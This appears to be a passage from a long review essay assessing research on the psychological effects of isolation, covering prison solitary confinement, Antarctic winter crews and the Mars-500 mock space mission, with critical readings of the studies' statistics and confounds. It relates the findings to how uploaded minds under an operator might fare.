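Self-harm is a useful measure because researchers can count injuries without relying on questionnaires. It is common in all prisons. *Risk factors for self-harm in prison*, a 2020 meta-analysis, cites estimates that 5 to 6% of male prisoners and 20 to 24% of female prisoners harm themselves each year, compared with less than 1% of adults outside prison.

*Solitary confinement and risk of self-harm among jail inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) examined the medical records of 244,699 stays in New York City's jails between January 2010 and January 2013. The records included 2,182 acts of self-harm, seven of them fatal. The 7.3% of stays that included any solitary confinement accounted for 53.3% of the acts, more than fourteen times as many per stay as among stays without it.

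The raw ratio exaggerates the effect. *From Punishment to Treatment*, which describes the same jail system, reports that half of the people who enter leave within about eight days. Someone who stays for a year has far more time both to break a rule and to hurt themselves. Kaba and colleagues adjusted for length of stay, age, sex, ethnicity and serious mental illness, and the link remained strong. Giguère and colleagues give its odds ratio as 10.15.

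Even so, the figures cover everyone who spent any time in solitary during their stay, so some of the self-harm may have happened before or after it. The jails also sometimes moved prisoners who hurt themselves out of solitary and into a treatment unit, which gave others a reason to do the same. This complicates the medical interpretation, but prisoners who hurt themselves to get out of solitary presumably found it worse than the injury.

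New York banned solitary confinement for adolescents in February 2015, which allowed a comparison closer to an experiment. Silverman, Solimo and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Association of Solitary Confinement Ban With Adolescent Self-Harm*, found that adolescents harmed themselves in 4.2% of stays before the ban and 3.4% after it. The abstract reports this drop as highly significant, but a simple test on the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.13. The rate of individual acts of self-harm fell more clearly, from 1.81 to 1.35 on the study's scale (p < 0.05). Other things in the jails may have changed at the same time. After adjustment, adolescents who had been in solitary were 1.51 times as likely to harm themselves as those who had not, a much smaller gap than Kaba and colleagues found.

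In a study of isolated prisoners in Louisiana, the odds of self-harm were nearly twice as high in disciplinary confinement as in administrative or protective confinement. Either the punishment raises the risk beyond the effect of isolation alone, or the prisoners who were punished were already more likely to hurt themselves.

Milder isolation, such as not sharing a cell, might matter too. *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment* (Stephenson, Harris and colleagues, 2025) followed new arrivals at a London prison for three months. Men who spent time in a single cell had about four times the odds of self-harm of those who always shared, but the confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 18.24. Some men also had single cells because of violence or severe trauma, which could itself affect their risk. Only 2 of the 82 men in the analysis went into solitary confinement, too few to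 estimate its effect.

The risk seems to continue after release. In the largest study that Luigi and colleagues reviewed, which covered 229,274 people, former prisoners who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide in the year after release as those who had not. The researchers adjusted for mental health treatment and criminal history. When Luigi and colleagues combined this study with a Danish one, the difference in deaths from all causes was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069), partly because they were pooling only two studies.

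### The Colorado study

O'Keefe and colleagues expected to confirm that long isolation makes people worse. They studied men in Colorado's prisons between 2007 and 2010. Men who broke serious rules went before a hearing that either sent them to administrative segregation or returned them to an ordinary unit. Those who returned were similar enough to the segregated men to serve as a comparison. The researchers split both groups into men with and without mental illness, making four groups, and added a fifth from a psychiatric prison. Of the 302 men they approached, 270 took part. About every three months for a year, the men filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, psychosis, anger, thinking and other problems.

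The isolated men had many symptoms, but so did most of the others. All the groups improved, mainly between the first and second tests, and then stayed much the same. The researchers classified 7% as having got worse over the year and 20% as having got better. Mentally ill men in isolation did not deteriorate faster than healthy ones.

In *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (2010), the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian argued that the questionnaires were worthless. Grassian had described the effects of solitary confinement in the 1980s and often testified for prisoners. He pointed out that showing weakness is dangerous in prison, and that the researchers had told the men the study was about how they were adjusting. A prisoner who hopes for parole will not want to say he is adjusting badly. The researchers also asked clinicians to rate the men, but these ratings were little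 help. Grassian thought the clinicians had probably only talked through the crack beside the cell door or bent down to the food slot.

Grassian's best evidence was the prison's record of psychiatric emergencies. The 59 mentally ill men in isolation had 37 episodes of self-harm or psychotic symptoms, compared with only 3 among the 33 in ordinary units. He calculated that a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times.

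That calculation wrongly treats every episode as independent. Jamie Fellner, a lawyer who sat on the study's advisory board, reports in Human Rights Watch's *What Should We Think about the Study on the Psychological Impact* (2011) that one man accounted for a third of the self-harm events and one for half of the psychotic episodes. If we count people instead of episodes, ten isolated men had a self-harm crisis, compared with two of the others. The difference still suggests harm, but in groups this small it could easily be chance.

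Maureen O'Keefe, who led the study, replied to the critics in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). She argued that the men were evidently willing to admit some distress, since they reported far more of it than people outside prison do, and that interviews, which the critics preferred, also depend on what prisoners choose to say. She conceded that her team had counted crises too loosely, including cases where a clinician only mentioned past hallucinations. By the same count, about twice as many men in the psychiatric prison had a crisis as mentally ill men in isolation did, and few people would conclude that psychiatric treatment had caused those crises.

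O'Keefe's answer about timing is less satisfying. The isolated men had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test. Most then waited in punishment cells for a place at the Colorado State Penitentiary, where the main part of the study took place, and the median gap between the first test and the one on arrival was 99 days. In *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, a commentary on the study, Peter Scharff Smith suggested that the damage may have been done before the measurements began. Many of the men had the symptoms of SHU syndrome at the start, and nobody knows when those symptoms began. Some men also moved between isolation and ordinary units during the year, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

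The prison was also unusually mild for its kind. Fellner describes outside windows, books, art supplies, some phone calls and visits, and radio and television for all but the men on the lowest level of privileges. Prisoners could see one another through the windows in their doors and apparently talked in sign language. Most could expect to earn their way out. Conditions were still uncomfortable, and "recreation" meant time in an empty indoor cell with air vents. But O'Keefe herself advises against applying the results to harsher prisons.

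The study is good evidence that a year in a relatively mild isolation unit does not make most prisoners steadily worse. It provides little evidence about the first weeks of isolation, or about prisons where prisoners cannot see anyone through their cell doors.

### Does isolation cause the symptoms?

Selection is the obvious alternative explanation for the figure of 0.45, and the odds ratios allow a rough check on it. Suppose 30% of prisoners in ordinary units have a mental disorder. With the higher odds ratio of 1.62, about 41% of isolated prisoners would have one. If a disorder adds a full standard deviation to a person's symptom score, selection alone produces a gap of

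(0.41 − 0.30) × 1 = 0.11,

which is only a quarter of the observed difference. With the lower ratio of 1.23 it produces about 0.05. So the number of prisoners with a diagnosis can't explain most of the gap.

But a diagnosis is a crude measure of who a person is. Prisons isolate people for fighting and defiance, and an angry, impulsive man may score badly on a symptom scale without having any diagnosis. Portland State University's *Solitary Confinement and the Well-Being of People in Prison* describes an Arizona study that tried to separate the effects of solitary from differences between the prisoners. Kevin Wright and his colleagues interviewed 326 men three times over a year, 122 in maximum custody and 204 in less restrictive units. The men in solitary were worse off on average, but the difference shrank when the researchers accounted for personality and ways of coping. When they compared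 each man with himself at different times, they found that moving into solitary did not consistently make symptoms significantly worse.

These results suggest that 0.45 overstates what isolation adds, but they may understate it. If months alone make a man less emotionally stable, adjusting for emotional stability removes part of the harm from the estimate. Comparing each man with himself also relies on those who changed units during the year, and a man who has already been isolated for two years may have little room to get worse.

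Other problems can lead studies to underestimate harm. Prisons often move the people who react worst out of solitary, so later comparisons leave them out. Prisoners may also hide their symptoms, as Grassian argued. An upload would have at least as much reason to hide symptoms if its operator could pause or alter it when something seemed wrong.

The results are harder still to interpret because the comparison group is also in prison. Its members have lost their homes and jobs, and many live with noise and the threat of violence. Fellner notes that for some mentally ill prisoners, a cell alone may be a refuge. The studies therefore measure what isolation adds to imprisonment, not the difference between isolation and ordinary life, which is what a newly started upload would experience. In Denmark, researchers found that prisoners in ordinary units became less depressed and anxious over their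 first months, while isolated prisoners did not. An isolated prisoner whose score never changes might therefore have improved in company.

It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from being alone. Luigi and colleagues cite evidence that hostile staff may trouble prisoners as much as the isolation does, and court cases have documented beatings and excessive use of restraints in these units. Isolation in prison probably still causes some psychological harm beyond that of prison itself. The average effect is likely smaller than 0.45, with a minority of people suffering much more.

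### How long is too long?

The 15-day limit in the Mandela Rules is best understood as a legal precaution. None of these studies measured what happens on the sixteenth day. Luigi and colleagues could not test whether longer isolation does more harm, because too few of the studies recorded how long people had been isolated.

The limited evidence is mixed. Canadian prisoners in solitary improved over two months, though they were more anxious and depressed than other prisoners. Danish prisoners in solitary stayed depressed for three months, and many left the study before it ended. In an older study, hostility rose with time in solitary, although isolated prisoners were no more hostile overall than others. In the Louisiana survey, each 90-day stay in disciplinary confinement raised the odds of later self-harm by 3%, so four stays would raise them by about 13%. That increase is small compared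 with the difference between disciplinary and other confinement in the same survey.

Much of the damage may come early and then level off, which would also fit the flat scores in Colorado. Alternatively, people who are still in isolation after a year may be the ones who can stand it. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations, and none tracked symptoms through more than a year of isolation.

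## What happens to crews who winter in Antarctica?

People who winter in Antarctica cannot leave either, but they chose to go, and they have work and company. They are the closest parallel to a small crew of uploads in shared surroundings, and their experience gives some idea of how far company protects people who cannot get away from one another.

### Nine months without a visitor

Concordia, a French-Italian research station on the Antarctic plateau, is about 1,000 km from the coast and 560 km from its nearest neighbour. Nobody can reach it between February and November. The 12 to 15 people who stay live through about four months of darkness, and the temperature averages −51°C. The European Space Agency (ESA) uses them as stand-ins for astronauts. ESA's *Taking samples at Concordia* (2019) adds that the thin air at 3,233 metres leaves their brains short of oxygen.

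*Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) describes a typical winter crew as four technicians, a plumber, a cook, a doctor and eight or nine scientists. They spend nearly all their time in 1,500 square metres of linked towers, one for sleeping and laboratories, one for noisy rooms such as the kitchen and gym, and one for machinery. The crews in the study had a satellite telephone and limited email but no internet.

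American stations are bigger. About 200 people winter at McMurdo, which is on the coast and has bars, a church and a fire station, and about 50 winter at the South Pole. *On the Ice*, a review by Palinkas from about 2000, reports that many of these crews' complaints were about each other. They had little privacy, there was a lot of gossip, and they worked, ate and relaxed with the same people. Many dealt with this by spending as much as 60% of their leisure time alone in their rooms.

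Contact with home could also cause distress. In most winters one or two people received a letter ending their marriage and could do nothing about it until spring. A station doctor told Palinkas about two crew members so distracted by family troubles that others had to take over their jobs until they could be flown out. Crews also tended to fall out with headquarters over late supplies, interference in their routines and messages that either side misread. Palinkas thinks that many of the winter's symptoms come from this lack of control. An upload would depend on its operator for far more than supplies, so it would have even less control.

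### The winter-over syndrome

In 1898–99, the crew of the *Belgica* became the first to winter in Antarctica. Their doctor, Frederick Cook, described men who grew depressed, slept badly and could not concentrate. Later doctors saw these symptoms so often that they named them winter-over syndrome, which combines low mood, irritability, insomnia and poor memory or concentration. Some people also drift into a mild trance, called the "Antarctic stare", and lose track of what is going on around them.

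Mild symptoms are very common. Of the people whom Palinkas and his colleagues interviewed at McMurdo after the winter of 1989, 64% reported trouble sleeping, 62% had felt depressed, 52% had difficulty with concentration or memory, and 48% had been more irritable than usual. These figures have no comparison group, and many people would report the same symptoms after an ordinary winter at home. But *Seasonal variation of depressive symptoms in Antarctica* (Palinkas, Cravalho and Browner, 1995) reports that depressive symptoms rose among 119 winterers followed over twelve months.

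Psychiatric disorders are much rarer. Palinkas puts the share of crew members who meet the criteria for one at about 5%. The USC School of Social Work gives the same figure in its summary of a review of polar expeditions that he wrote with the psychologist Peter Suedfeld, as does The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Their agreement adds little support, because all three sources draw largely on the work of Palinkas and his colleagues. At least one count is higher, at 12.5%.

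Five per cent is no more than one would expect in the general population, but most stations screen out anyone with a psychiatric history, so the rate among crews should be lower. An illness also matters more in a small group. If each person has a 5% chance of becoming ill, independently of the others, about half of all crews of 13 will have at least one member who becomes ill, as will about a quarter of crews of six.

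In more recent work too, winterers lost good feelings more than they gained bad ones. For *Mental Health, Physical Symptoms and Biomarkers of Stress during Prolonged Exposure* (2021), Alfano, Bower and colleagues questioned 110 people at McMurdo and the South Pole every month for up to nine months. Participants felt steadily less inspired, determined and in control, and became more restless, inattentive and sleepy, but they did not become reliably more anxious (p = 0.19). Seven had to be evacuated in emergencies for medical or behavioural reasons, so the later averages probably underrepresent the people in the worst state.

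Reported rates of psychological problems vary a good deal between stations. At a Ukrainian station, *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine* reports disturbed sleep, headaches and low mood in 95% of the crew during winter and in about half at other times. At the Indian station Maitri, *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions* describes psychological problems as rare and suggests that good recreation facilities may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the Indian paper counted visits to the doctor, and people who sleep badly often don't go.

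Isolation is only one possible cause. Without daylight the body clock drifts later and sleep breaks up, as *Living on the edge* describes. Long exposure to cold changes the activity of the thyroid gland, which can lower mood, and at Concordia the thin air disturbs sleep as well. But winterers told Palinkas that isolation and confinement were harder to bear than the cold and dark. In records of 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, he also found fewer mood symptoms at the stations with the harsher surroundings, the opposite of what one would expect if the weather were mainly to blame. (The harsher stations may have attracted tougher people.)

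### Twelve people with sensors around their necks

The most detailed study of how a winter crew gets on, *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026), followed one crew of twelve at Concordia over a ten-month mission. The crew were Italian and French, apart from a doctor from a third country. In months 1, 3, 6 and 9, they filled in questionnaires about loneliness, suspicion, conflict, cohesion and their own performance, with 9 to 12 people responding each time.

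For two weeks in each of those months, they also wore small radio sensors on their chests during the day. The sensors registered a contact when two wearers faced each other less than about 1.5 metres apart. Other sensors on the walls showed which rooms people met in.

The crew's relations got worse on almost every measure. Cantisani and colleagues fitted an average line to the scores over time, and its slope was +2.42 for loneliness (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 4.01), −0.42 for cohesion (−0.59 to −0.27) and +0.35 for conflict (0.19 to 0.53). These slopes make sense only as changes from one questionnaire to the next. If cohesion had fallen by 0.42 every month, it would have lost 3.4 points in eight months on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. Between the first questionnaire and the fourth there are three steps, so the total changes are

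loneliness: 3 × 2.42 ≈ +7 points, on a scale from 20 to 80

cohesion: 3 × −0.42 ≈ −1.3 points, on a scale from 1 to 5

conflict: 3 × 0.35 ≈ +1 point, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The drop in cohesion is large enough to take a crew from agreeing that they felt united to being rather unsure. The rise in loneliness is more modest, but it occurred even though the crews ate dinner together every night.

The evidence on suspicion is weaker. The questionnaire measured "ideas of reference", such as thinking that crewmates are gossiping about you, and the belief that they mean you harm. An overall test found no reliable change in either. Cantisani and colleagues then saw on the graph that ideas of reference had jumped between months 3 and 6, and tested that jump on its own. The average score had risen from 18.5 to 22.4 on a scale from 16 to 80, and they report t(11) = −2.11 and P = 0.03.

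Those two numbers are consistent only if the test was one-tailed, meaning that it tested only for a rise, not a fall. The usual two-tailed test gives a P of about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The paper doesn't say which test it used, though it describes its correlations as two-tailed. A one-tailed test is hard to justify here because the researchers chose which months to compare after seeing the scores. The fitted lines give somewhat better support, with slopes of +1.35 for ideas of reference and +2.35 for thoughts of persecution, but the lower bound of the first slope's confidence interval is 0.07, barely above zero.

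One person scored above 40 on both parts, which is severe by the questionnaire's thresholds. The researchers still found the jump in ideas of reference when they left this person out. But this person's scores may matter more than the average to anyone responsible for a crew.

When crew members spent more time close to others than was usual for them, they also tended to report more conflict and suspicion, less cohesion and worse performance. They may even have been lonelier (P = 0.06). Cantisani and colleagues conclude that the strain may come less from isolation itself than from months at close quarters.

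That is plausible and fits what Palinkas heard about gossip and privacy, but a correlation can't establish it. A breakdown in the water system could make people both spend more time together and argue more. A lonely person might also seek out company and find it disappointing. The sensor data can't settle this because the sensors recorded quarrels and friendly chats the same way. The analysis also treats the 48 observations as independent, although they come from twelve people who each answered four times.

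Another problem is that the paper contradicts itself about whether contact rose or fell. According to its results section, people spent less time together per day in month 9 than in month 1, but according to its discussion section, interactions tended to increase. If contact rose over the winter, it might be linked to conflict only because both increased over time. If contact fell while conflict rose, a shared trend would not explain the link, which would make it harder to dismiss.

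Missing data make the link between more contact and more suspicion hard to interpret. The wearable sensors recorded no contact on about 40% of days, compared with about 10% for the wall sensors, so people were evidently not wearing theirs. The doctor noticed that some did this on purpose, occasionally when they were avoiding everybody. The missing data probably didn't create the link. If people took their sensors off when they felt most suspicious, the sensors would have recorded little contact at those times, which would hide such a link.

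The crew also divided by nationality, with Italians and French each spending more time with their compatriots. The pattern was clearest in month 9 and remained when the researchers allowed for the number of possible pairs. Language is an obvious reason, and jobs may be another, since technicians work together.

All of this comes from one crew of twelve. Two members left for medical reasons after the first round of measurements and were replaced by newcomers, which might itself have unsettled the group. Palinkas compared three crews from successive winters at the South Pole. One split into three cliques of five, which spent their free time in the biomedical building, the library and the bar, while six people belonged to no group. In another, 16 people thought of themselves as one group, with the rest more loosely attached. The third was a mixture. The crew with cliques was more tense, depressed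 and angry throughout the winter than the united one. Three crews are too few to tell whether cliques make people miserable or miserable people form cliques, but evidently not every crew has a bad winter as a group.

### Does mood sink in the third quarter?

In 1991 Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning proposed that people in isolation feel worst just after the midpoint of a mission, however long it is. This became known as the third-quarter effect. One appealing explanation is that people realise at the halfway mark that they have as much left to endure as they have already endured, and the end is still too far away to look forward to.

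In some studies, mood worsened partway through isolation. At the South Pole between 1991 and 1994, crews had worse moods from July to October than from March to June. The two Concordia crews that Sandal and colleagues followed felt least positive around midwinter, which fell in their third quarter. The pattern also appears outside polar regions. In *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms*, a study of Chinese sailors on a long voyage, more than 70% became more depressed and anxious during the first half and then recovered during the second.

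But these patterns differ. The sailors were at their worst around the middle and improved in the third quarter, when they should have suffered most. The South Pole crews' mood stayed low until the end of winter. Palinkas counts this as a sign of the effect, yet elsewhere in the same review he writes that the symptoms of winter-over syndrome peak at midwinter, ease in the third quarter and return at the end. If all of these patterns support the effect, it is hard to see what evidence could refute it.

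Other crews show no dip. Palinkas and Houseal (2000), in *Stages of Change in Mood and Behavior During a Winter in Antarctica*, studied 87 people at three stations in 1991, and those at the South Pole became less tense, depressed and angry as the winter went on. Good feelings fell at a roughly steady rate among the people Alfano and colleagues followed. Loneliness also rose over the whole mission in the 2026 Concordia study, though four measurements can't show much about how it changed along the way. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review from 2024, notes that several studies have failed to find the effect and calls its existence controversial.

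Even where a dip appears, its cause is hard to identify from an Antarctic winter. The third quarter of the stay coincides with the darkest and coldest months, as Sandal and colleagues point out, so either the stage of the stay or the season could explain the dip. To separate the two, researchers would need missions of different lengths that begin in different seasons, or missions under ordinary lighting.

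If the usual explanation is right, the third-quarter drop in morale also depends on knowing when the mission will end. An upload with no agreed end date would have no midpoint, so it would avoid that drop but would also miss the relief of nearing the end.

### Psychological hibernation

Sandal and colleagues offer a different account of midwinter. They asked 27 people in two Concordia crews to fill in monthly questionnaires about their feelings and how they dealt with problems, and to keep a sleep diary. The researchers expected people to do less to solve their problems and more to avoid them as the winter wore on.

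Instead, by midwinter people were less likely to tackle a problem, distract themselves from it, avoid it or tell themselves that things could be worse. They also had fewer positive feelings, but their negative feelings started low and stayed low. Sandal and colleagues compare this to hibernation. When little can happen and nobody can leave, it may make sense to care and expect less until spring.

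The idea is attractive because it explains why people could become emotionally flat without being distressed. It also suggests a less worrying reason why an upload might stop asking for visitors, which is that it may just be coping sensibly with a long wait.

The evidence also allows less positive interpretations. Sandal and colleagues admit that the crew may not have wanted to report distress, and that emotional detachment is also a symptom of burnout. People might also have reported less coping because they had fewer problems in midwinter, or because they were tired of the questionnaire.

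If the crews were in a kind of hibernation, they should have recovered as the winter ended. Positive feelings recovered somewhat in the last five months, with a correlation of 0.40 between the month and the score, and so did the habit of thinking comforting thoughts (0.39). Active problem solving barely recovered (0.04). Scores for all four ways of coping also show a marked straight-line trend, which suggests that people ended the winter with lower scores than they started with. The study finished while the crews were still at the station, so it can't show whether they recovered fully after they got home.

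### Brain scans of winter crews

In 2019 the physiologist Alexander Stahn and his colleagues reported that wintering seems to shrink part of the brain. They scanned nine people before and after a long stay at Neumayer III, a German station, and compared them with people who stayed at home. Most attention went to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps form memories and may produce new neurons in adults. It lost 7.2% of its volume on average, according to *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026).

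Live Science's *Lonely Antarctic Expeditions Shrink People's Brains* adds that the crew's blood levels of BDNF, a protein that helps neurons grow and survive, fell by about 45% and were still low a month and a half after the crew returned. The people whose BDNF fell furthest also lost the most volume in the dentate gyrus. A real biological change would be expected to produce this pattern, while noise in the scans would not, but with nine people a correlation can easily arise by chance.

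Isolation might explain this result, but the thin air at Concordia can't, because Neumayer III is near sea level. Choukér and Stahn (2020), in *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history*, cite experiments in which connections in the hippocampus strengthened less in rodents kept alone. Memory relies on this strengthening. But the crew also lived through months of darkness, with a white landscape outside and the same few rooms inside, and Science News' *Scientists’ brains shrank a bit after an extended stay in Antarctica* gives monotony as a possible cause. Because all nine people experienced these conditions at the same time, the study can't show which one caused the result. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain*, Stahn himself advises caution because the group was so small.

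A larger study has since made the result look more solid and less worrying. For *Transient gray matter decline during antarctic isolation* (2025), Roalf, Basner and colleagues scanned 25 people who spent a year at Concordia and 25 who did not, before the mission, straight afterwards and five months later. The Week's *Brain scans reveal changes due to exposure to extreme conditions* (2025) reports less grey matter after the mission in several regions, including the hippocampus and the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses.

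The losses in brain volume were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations in the parietal lobe, and almost all had reversed five months later, except in the thalamus (*long periods of social isolation can physically shrink the brain*, an account on Earth.com).

According to the same account, people who slept longer and more soundly lost less. Dead neurons would not have grown back in five months, so most of the shrinkage probably came from something milder, such as a change in fluid or in the connections between cells. Altitude may also have contributed at Concordia.

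Shrinkage would matter most if it made people think less well, and the evidence for that is mixed. Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues (2016), in *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions*, tested a Concordia crew during the winter and found no detectable decline. They had no tests from before the expedition and no comparison group, so they could have missed an early drop. Sandal and colleagues cite other work that did find impairment. An MRI scanner now at Concordia, described in Healthcare in Europe's *First MRI in Antarctica to study brains in space*, may show when the changes begin, because researchers can scan a crew during the winter instead of waiting until they come home.

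### What winterers gain

Many people enjoy the winter, and some go back. Nine of the 27 people in Sandal and colleagues' study had wintered in Antarctica before. According to the USC summary, most people on polar expeditions enjoy the challenge, though as many as half may have spells of depression, poor sleep or conflict. Winterers often describe personal growth, and they take pride in belonging to a small group with its own customs. At the South Pole, people join the Three Hundred Club by sitting in a 200°F sauna and then running outside at −100°F wearing only boots.

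Some people's mood even improves over the winter. Among the 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, symptoms rose from early to late winter in 63%, stayed the same in 8.5% and fell in 28.4%. The men who improved tended to need company less than the others did.

The most surprising claim is that wintering is good for people's health. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas, 1986) tested whether navy men were more likely to end up in hospital after a winter in Antarctica. Palinkas's later review reports that, over an average follow-up of about five and a half years, the men who had wintered had 20% fewer first admissions than 2,396 others who had volunteered and passed the same screening, but whom the navy had posted elsewhere because there were too few places. Admissions for mental disorders were 36% lower, but this difference could have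 been chance.

This is a better comparison than most, because both groups wanted to go and were fit to go. But the largest difference was in tumours, with 73% fewer admissions, and it is hard to see how a winter at a polar station would prevent cancer. The navy may have picked the healthiest volunteers, or there may have been too few cases for the difference to be reliable. The men also knew roughly when a ship or plane would come for them. The study is decent evidence that one winter under those conditions did most of them no lasting harm, but much weaker evidence that it did them good.

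## What did Mars-500 and other mock space missions find?

Mock space missions isolate people as an Antarctic winter does, but without most of the harsh surroundings. Volunteers live for months in a closed habitat at a comfortable temperature and act as if they were travelling to Mars or already there. They live with confinement, monotony, the same few companions and a mission control that plans their days. A crew of uploads would face all of these conditions, with the operator in place of mission control.

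### Mars-500

The longest of these missions, Mars-500, took place at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. Six men aged 27 to 38 (three Russians, two western Europeans and one from China) spent 520 days in linked modules totalling 550 cubic metres, about the volume of two modest houses. Like astronauts, they had backgrounds in fields such as engineering and medicine, and they had trained together.

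On working days the crew had breakfast at eight, inspected the habitat, held meetings, and then did experiments and exercise until supper at about half past seven. The organisers sometimes staged emergencies. Cameras covered the common areas, so only the bedrooms and washrooms were private. From day 54 to day 470, messages to and from mission control were delayed, as they would be on a real flight. Around the midpoint the crew spent 30 days in simulated orbit around Mars, and three of them walked on a mock Martian surface.

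The most useful results come from two papers by Basner, Dinges and colleagues. *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis* (2013) reports how much the men moved and slept, and *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014) covers mood and conflict.

Each man wore a wrist monitor that recorded his movements every minute, and software used the record to classify him as active, resting or asleep. Once a week he filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, which covers the severity of 21 symptoms, though the researchers left out the question about suicide. He also rated how well 37 adjectives described his mood, and marked his stress, tiredness and workload along a line. Another questionnaire asked whether he had been in conflict with a crewmate or with mission control, but not who the other person was. In a three-minute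 attention test, he pressed a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen, which people who are short of sleep tend to do late or not at all.

The men completed every questionnaire and every attention test, so the researchers had 74 weeks of answers from each of them.

### Less movement and more sleep

As the mission went on, the men moved less and slept more. In the last 130 days, the average man was active for 1.12 fewer hours a day than in the first 130. He spent 0.59 of those hours asleep and most of the rest lying or sitting still. The crew also lived in dimmer light, although they controlled the lamps. Basner and colleagues compare this pattern to torpor in animals. It also resembles the "psychological hibernation" of the Concordia crews, but here the evidence comes from wrist monitors instead of questionnaires.

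The change may have been healthier than it sounds. The monitors recorded 7.12 hours of sleep a night in the first quarter and 7.71 in the last. They overestimate sleep by about 26 minutes, so the true figures were probably nearer 6.7 and 7.3 hours. The men had been busy at the start and may have been short of sleep. Their attention scores improved in the second half of the mission, which supports that explanation. But they went on sleeping longer after their workload had levelled off, so catching up can't be the whole explanation.

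In the final 20 days the crew suddenly became more active again, although they had no more work than before. The mission's managers thought the crew were looking forward to getting out.

### How the six men differed

These averages combine six very different experiences. The researchers identified the men only by letters to protect their privacy. After the mission, each man named the two crewmates he had talked to most.

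| Man | Sleep | Mood and stress | Crewmates who named him |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Longest in the crew (7.9 hours), with more and more daytime naps | No depressive symptoms reported | None |
| b | Drifted to a 25-hour day | No depressive symptoms reported | Few |
| c | No lasting change | No depressive symptoms reported, but often tired | Many |
| d | No lasting change | Low stress and tiredness, high energy | Many |
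| e | Regular hours | Depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks | Few |
| f | Shortest in the crew (6.5 hours), with worsening insomnia | Highest stress and tiredness | One |

The depressive symptoms were concentrated in crew member e. In most weeks they were too mild to count as depression, but his score reached the range for mild depression in seven weeks and for moderate depression in one. His most common complaints were changed sleep, tiredness, loss of pleasure, guilt and a feeling that he was being punished. Crew member f had 64% of the crew's lapses on the attention test.

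Crew member b did not keep to a 24-hour day. Most people's body clocks run slightly slow, at about 24.2 hours, and daylight corrects them every morning. Without daylight, b settled into a cycle of 24.98 hours. He got up about an hour later each day, went right round the clock in three and a half weeks, and lived through only about 500 of his own days in 520 calendar days. He still came to breakfast between eight and ten, even when this was the middle of his night.

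Between them, a and b were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others slept, for 2,498 hours, a fifth of the mission. This may be one reason their crewmates seldom named them.

Only crew members c and d had neither disturbed sleep nor obvious distress, and the others also talked to these two men most. Good company may have kept them well, or the others may have preferred to talk to people who were well, but the study can't show which.

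The crew's average depression score for the whole mission was 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, which looks like a crew without a care. But if five men had scored zero every week, the sixth would have averaged

6 × 2.2 = 13.2,

so an average close to zero is compatible with one man being unhappy nearly all the time. Basner and colleagues also report that depression scores rose in the second half, mainly because of e. (They give 2.8 and 3.1 as the scores for the two halves, but both are higher than the average for the whole mission, which is impossible. These are probably the scores for the last two quarters.)

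Cognitive tests show the same pattern. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* notes that studies of several long mock missions and polar winters found no cognitive decline in crews as a whole, but that some individuals did worse, including people with depressive symptoms or too little sleep.

### Differences that lasted

To find out whether the men really differed or just had bad weeks at different times, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation for each rating:

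variation between men ÷ (variation between men + variation within each man).

Differences between the men accounted for 68% of the variation in depression ratings, and for an average of 55% across all the ratings. The rest came from changes in each man's answers from week to week. Most of the problems began early in the mission and persisted, so a trial much shorter than 520 days might have revealed them.

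If reactions to confinement depend mostly on the person, as they seem to have done here, a crew of six copies of d might all do well and a crew of six copies of e might all be miserable. A crew of different people would at least spread the risk.

### Were the others as well as they said?

Before the mission, the men took a test of how much people describe themselves as better than they are. Crew member e, who seemed the saddest, scored lowest, so he may also have been the most honest. Basner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may have had symptoms without reporting them.

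Their own results give a reason to suspect this. One question on the depression questionnaire asks about changes in sleep. The wrist monitors showed that a was sleeping more and more in the daytime and that b was no longer keeping to a 24-hour day, yet neither man ticked that question, or any other, in 74 weeks. Their new hours began in the first month, so they may have stopped thinking of them as a change. But it is hard to believe that anyone could go 17 months without one bad week for sleep, energy or appetite.

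The man with insomnia, f, reported plenty of stress even though he also scored high on the honesty test's self-flattery scale, so a wish to look good didn't silence everyone. Real astronauts have a stronger motive to hide stress, because they fear losing their flight status, as *Affective health and countermeasures in long-duration space exploration* points out.

Crew members may disclose more in diaries. Kass and Kass (2025), in *Gleaning from Diaries in Long-Duration Isolation*, studied the journals of an earlier Moscow crew, whose members said they could express themselves better in journals and interviews than on questionnaires.

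### Quarrels with mission control

The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. Two crewmates, identified as e and f, made about 85% of the reports, leaving roughly seven from the other four men over 17 months. Since both men in a quarrel could report it, the eight reports of conflict between crewmates may represent as few as four quarrels.

Space psychologists have long suspected crews of displacement, or taking out their anger at each other on outsiders such as mission control. This would make sense in a sealed habitat, where someone who shouts at a crewmate still has to eat supper with them.

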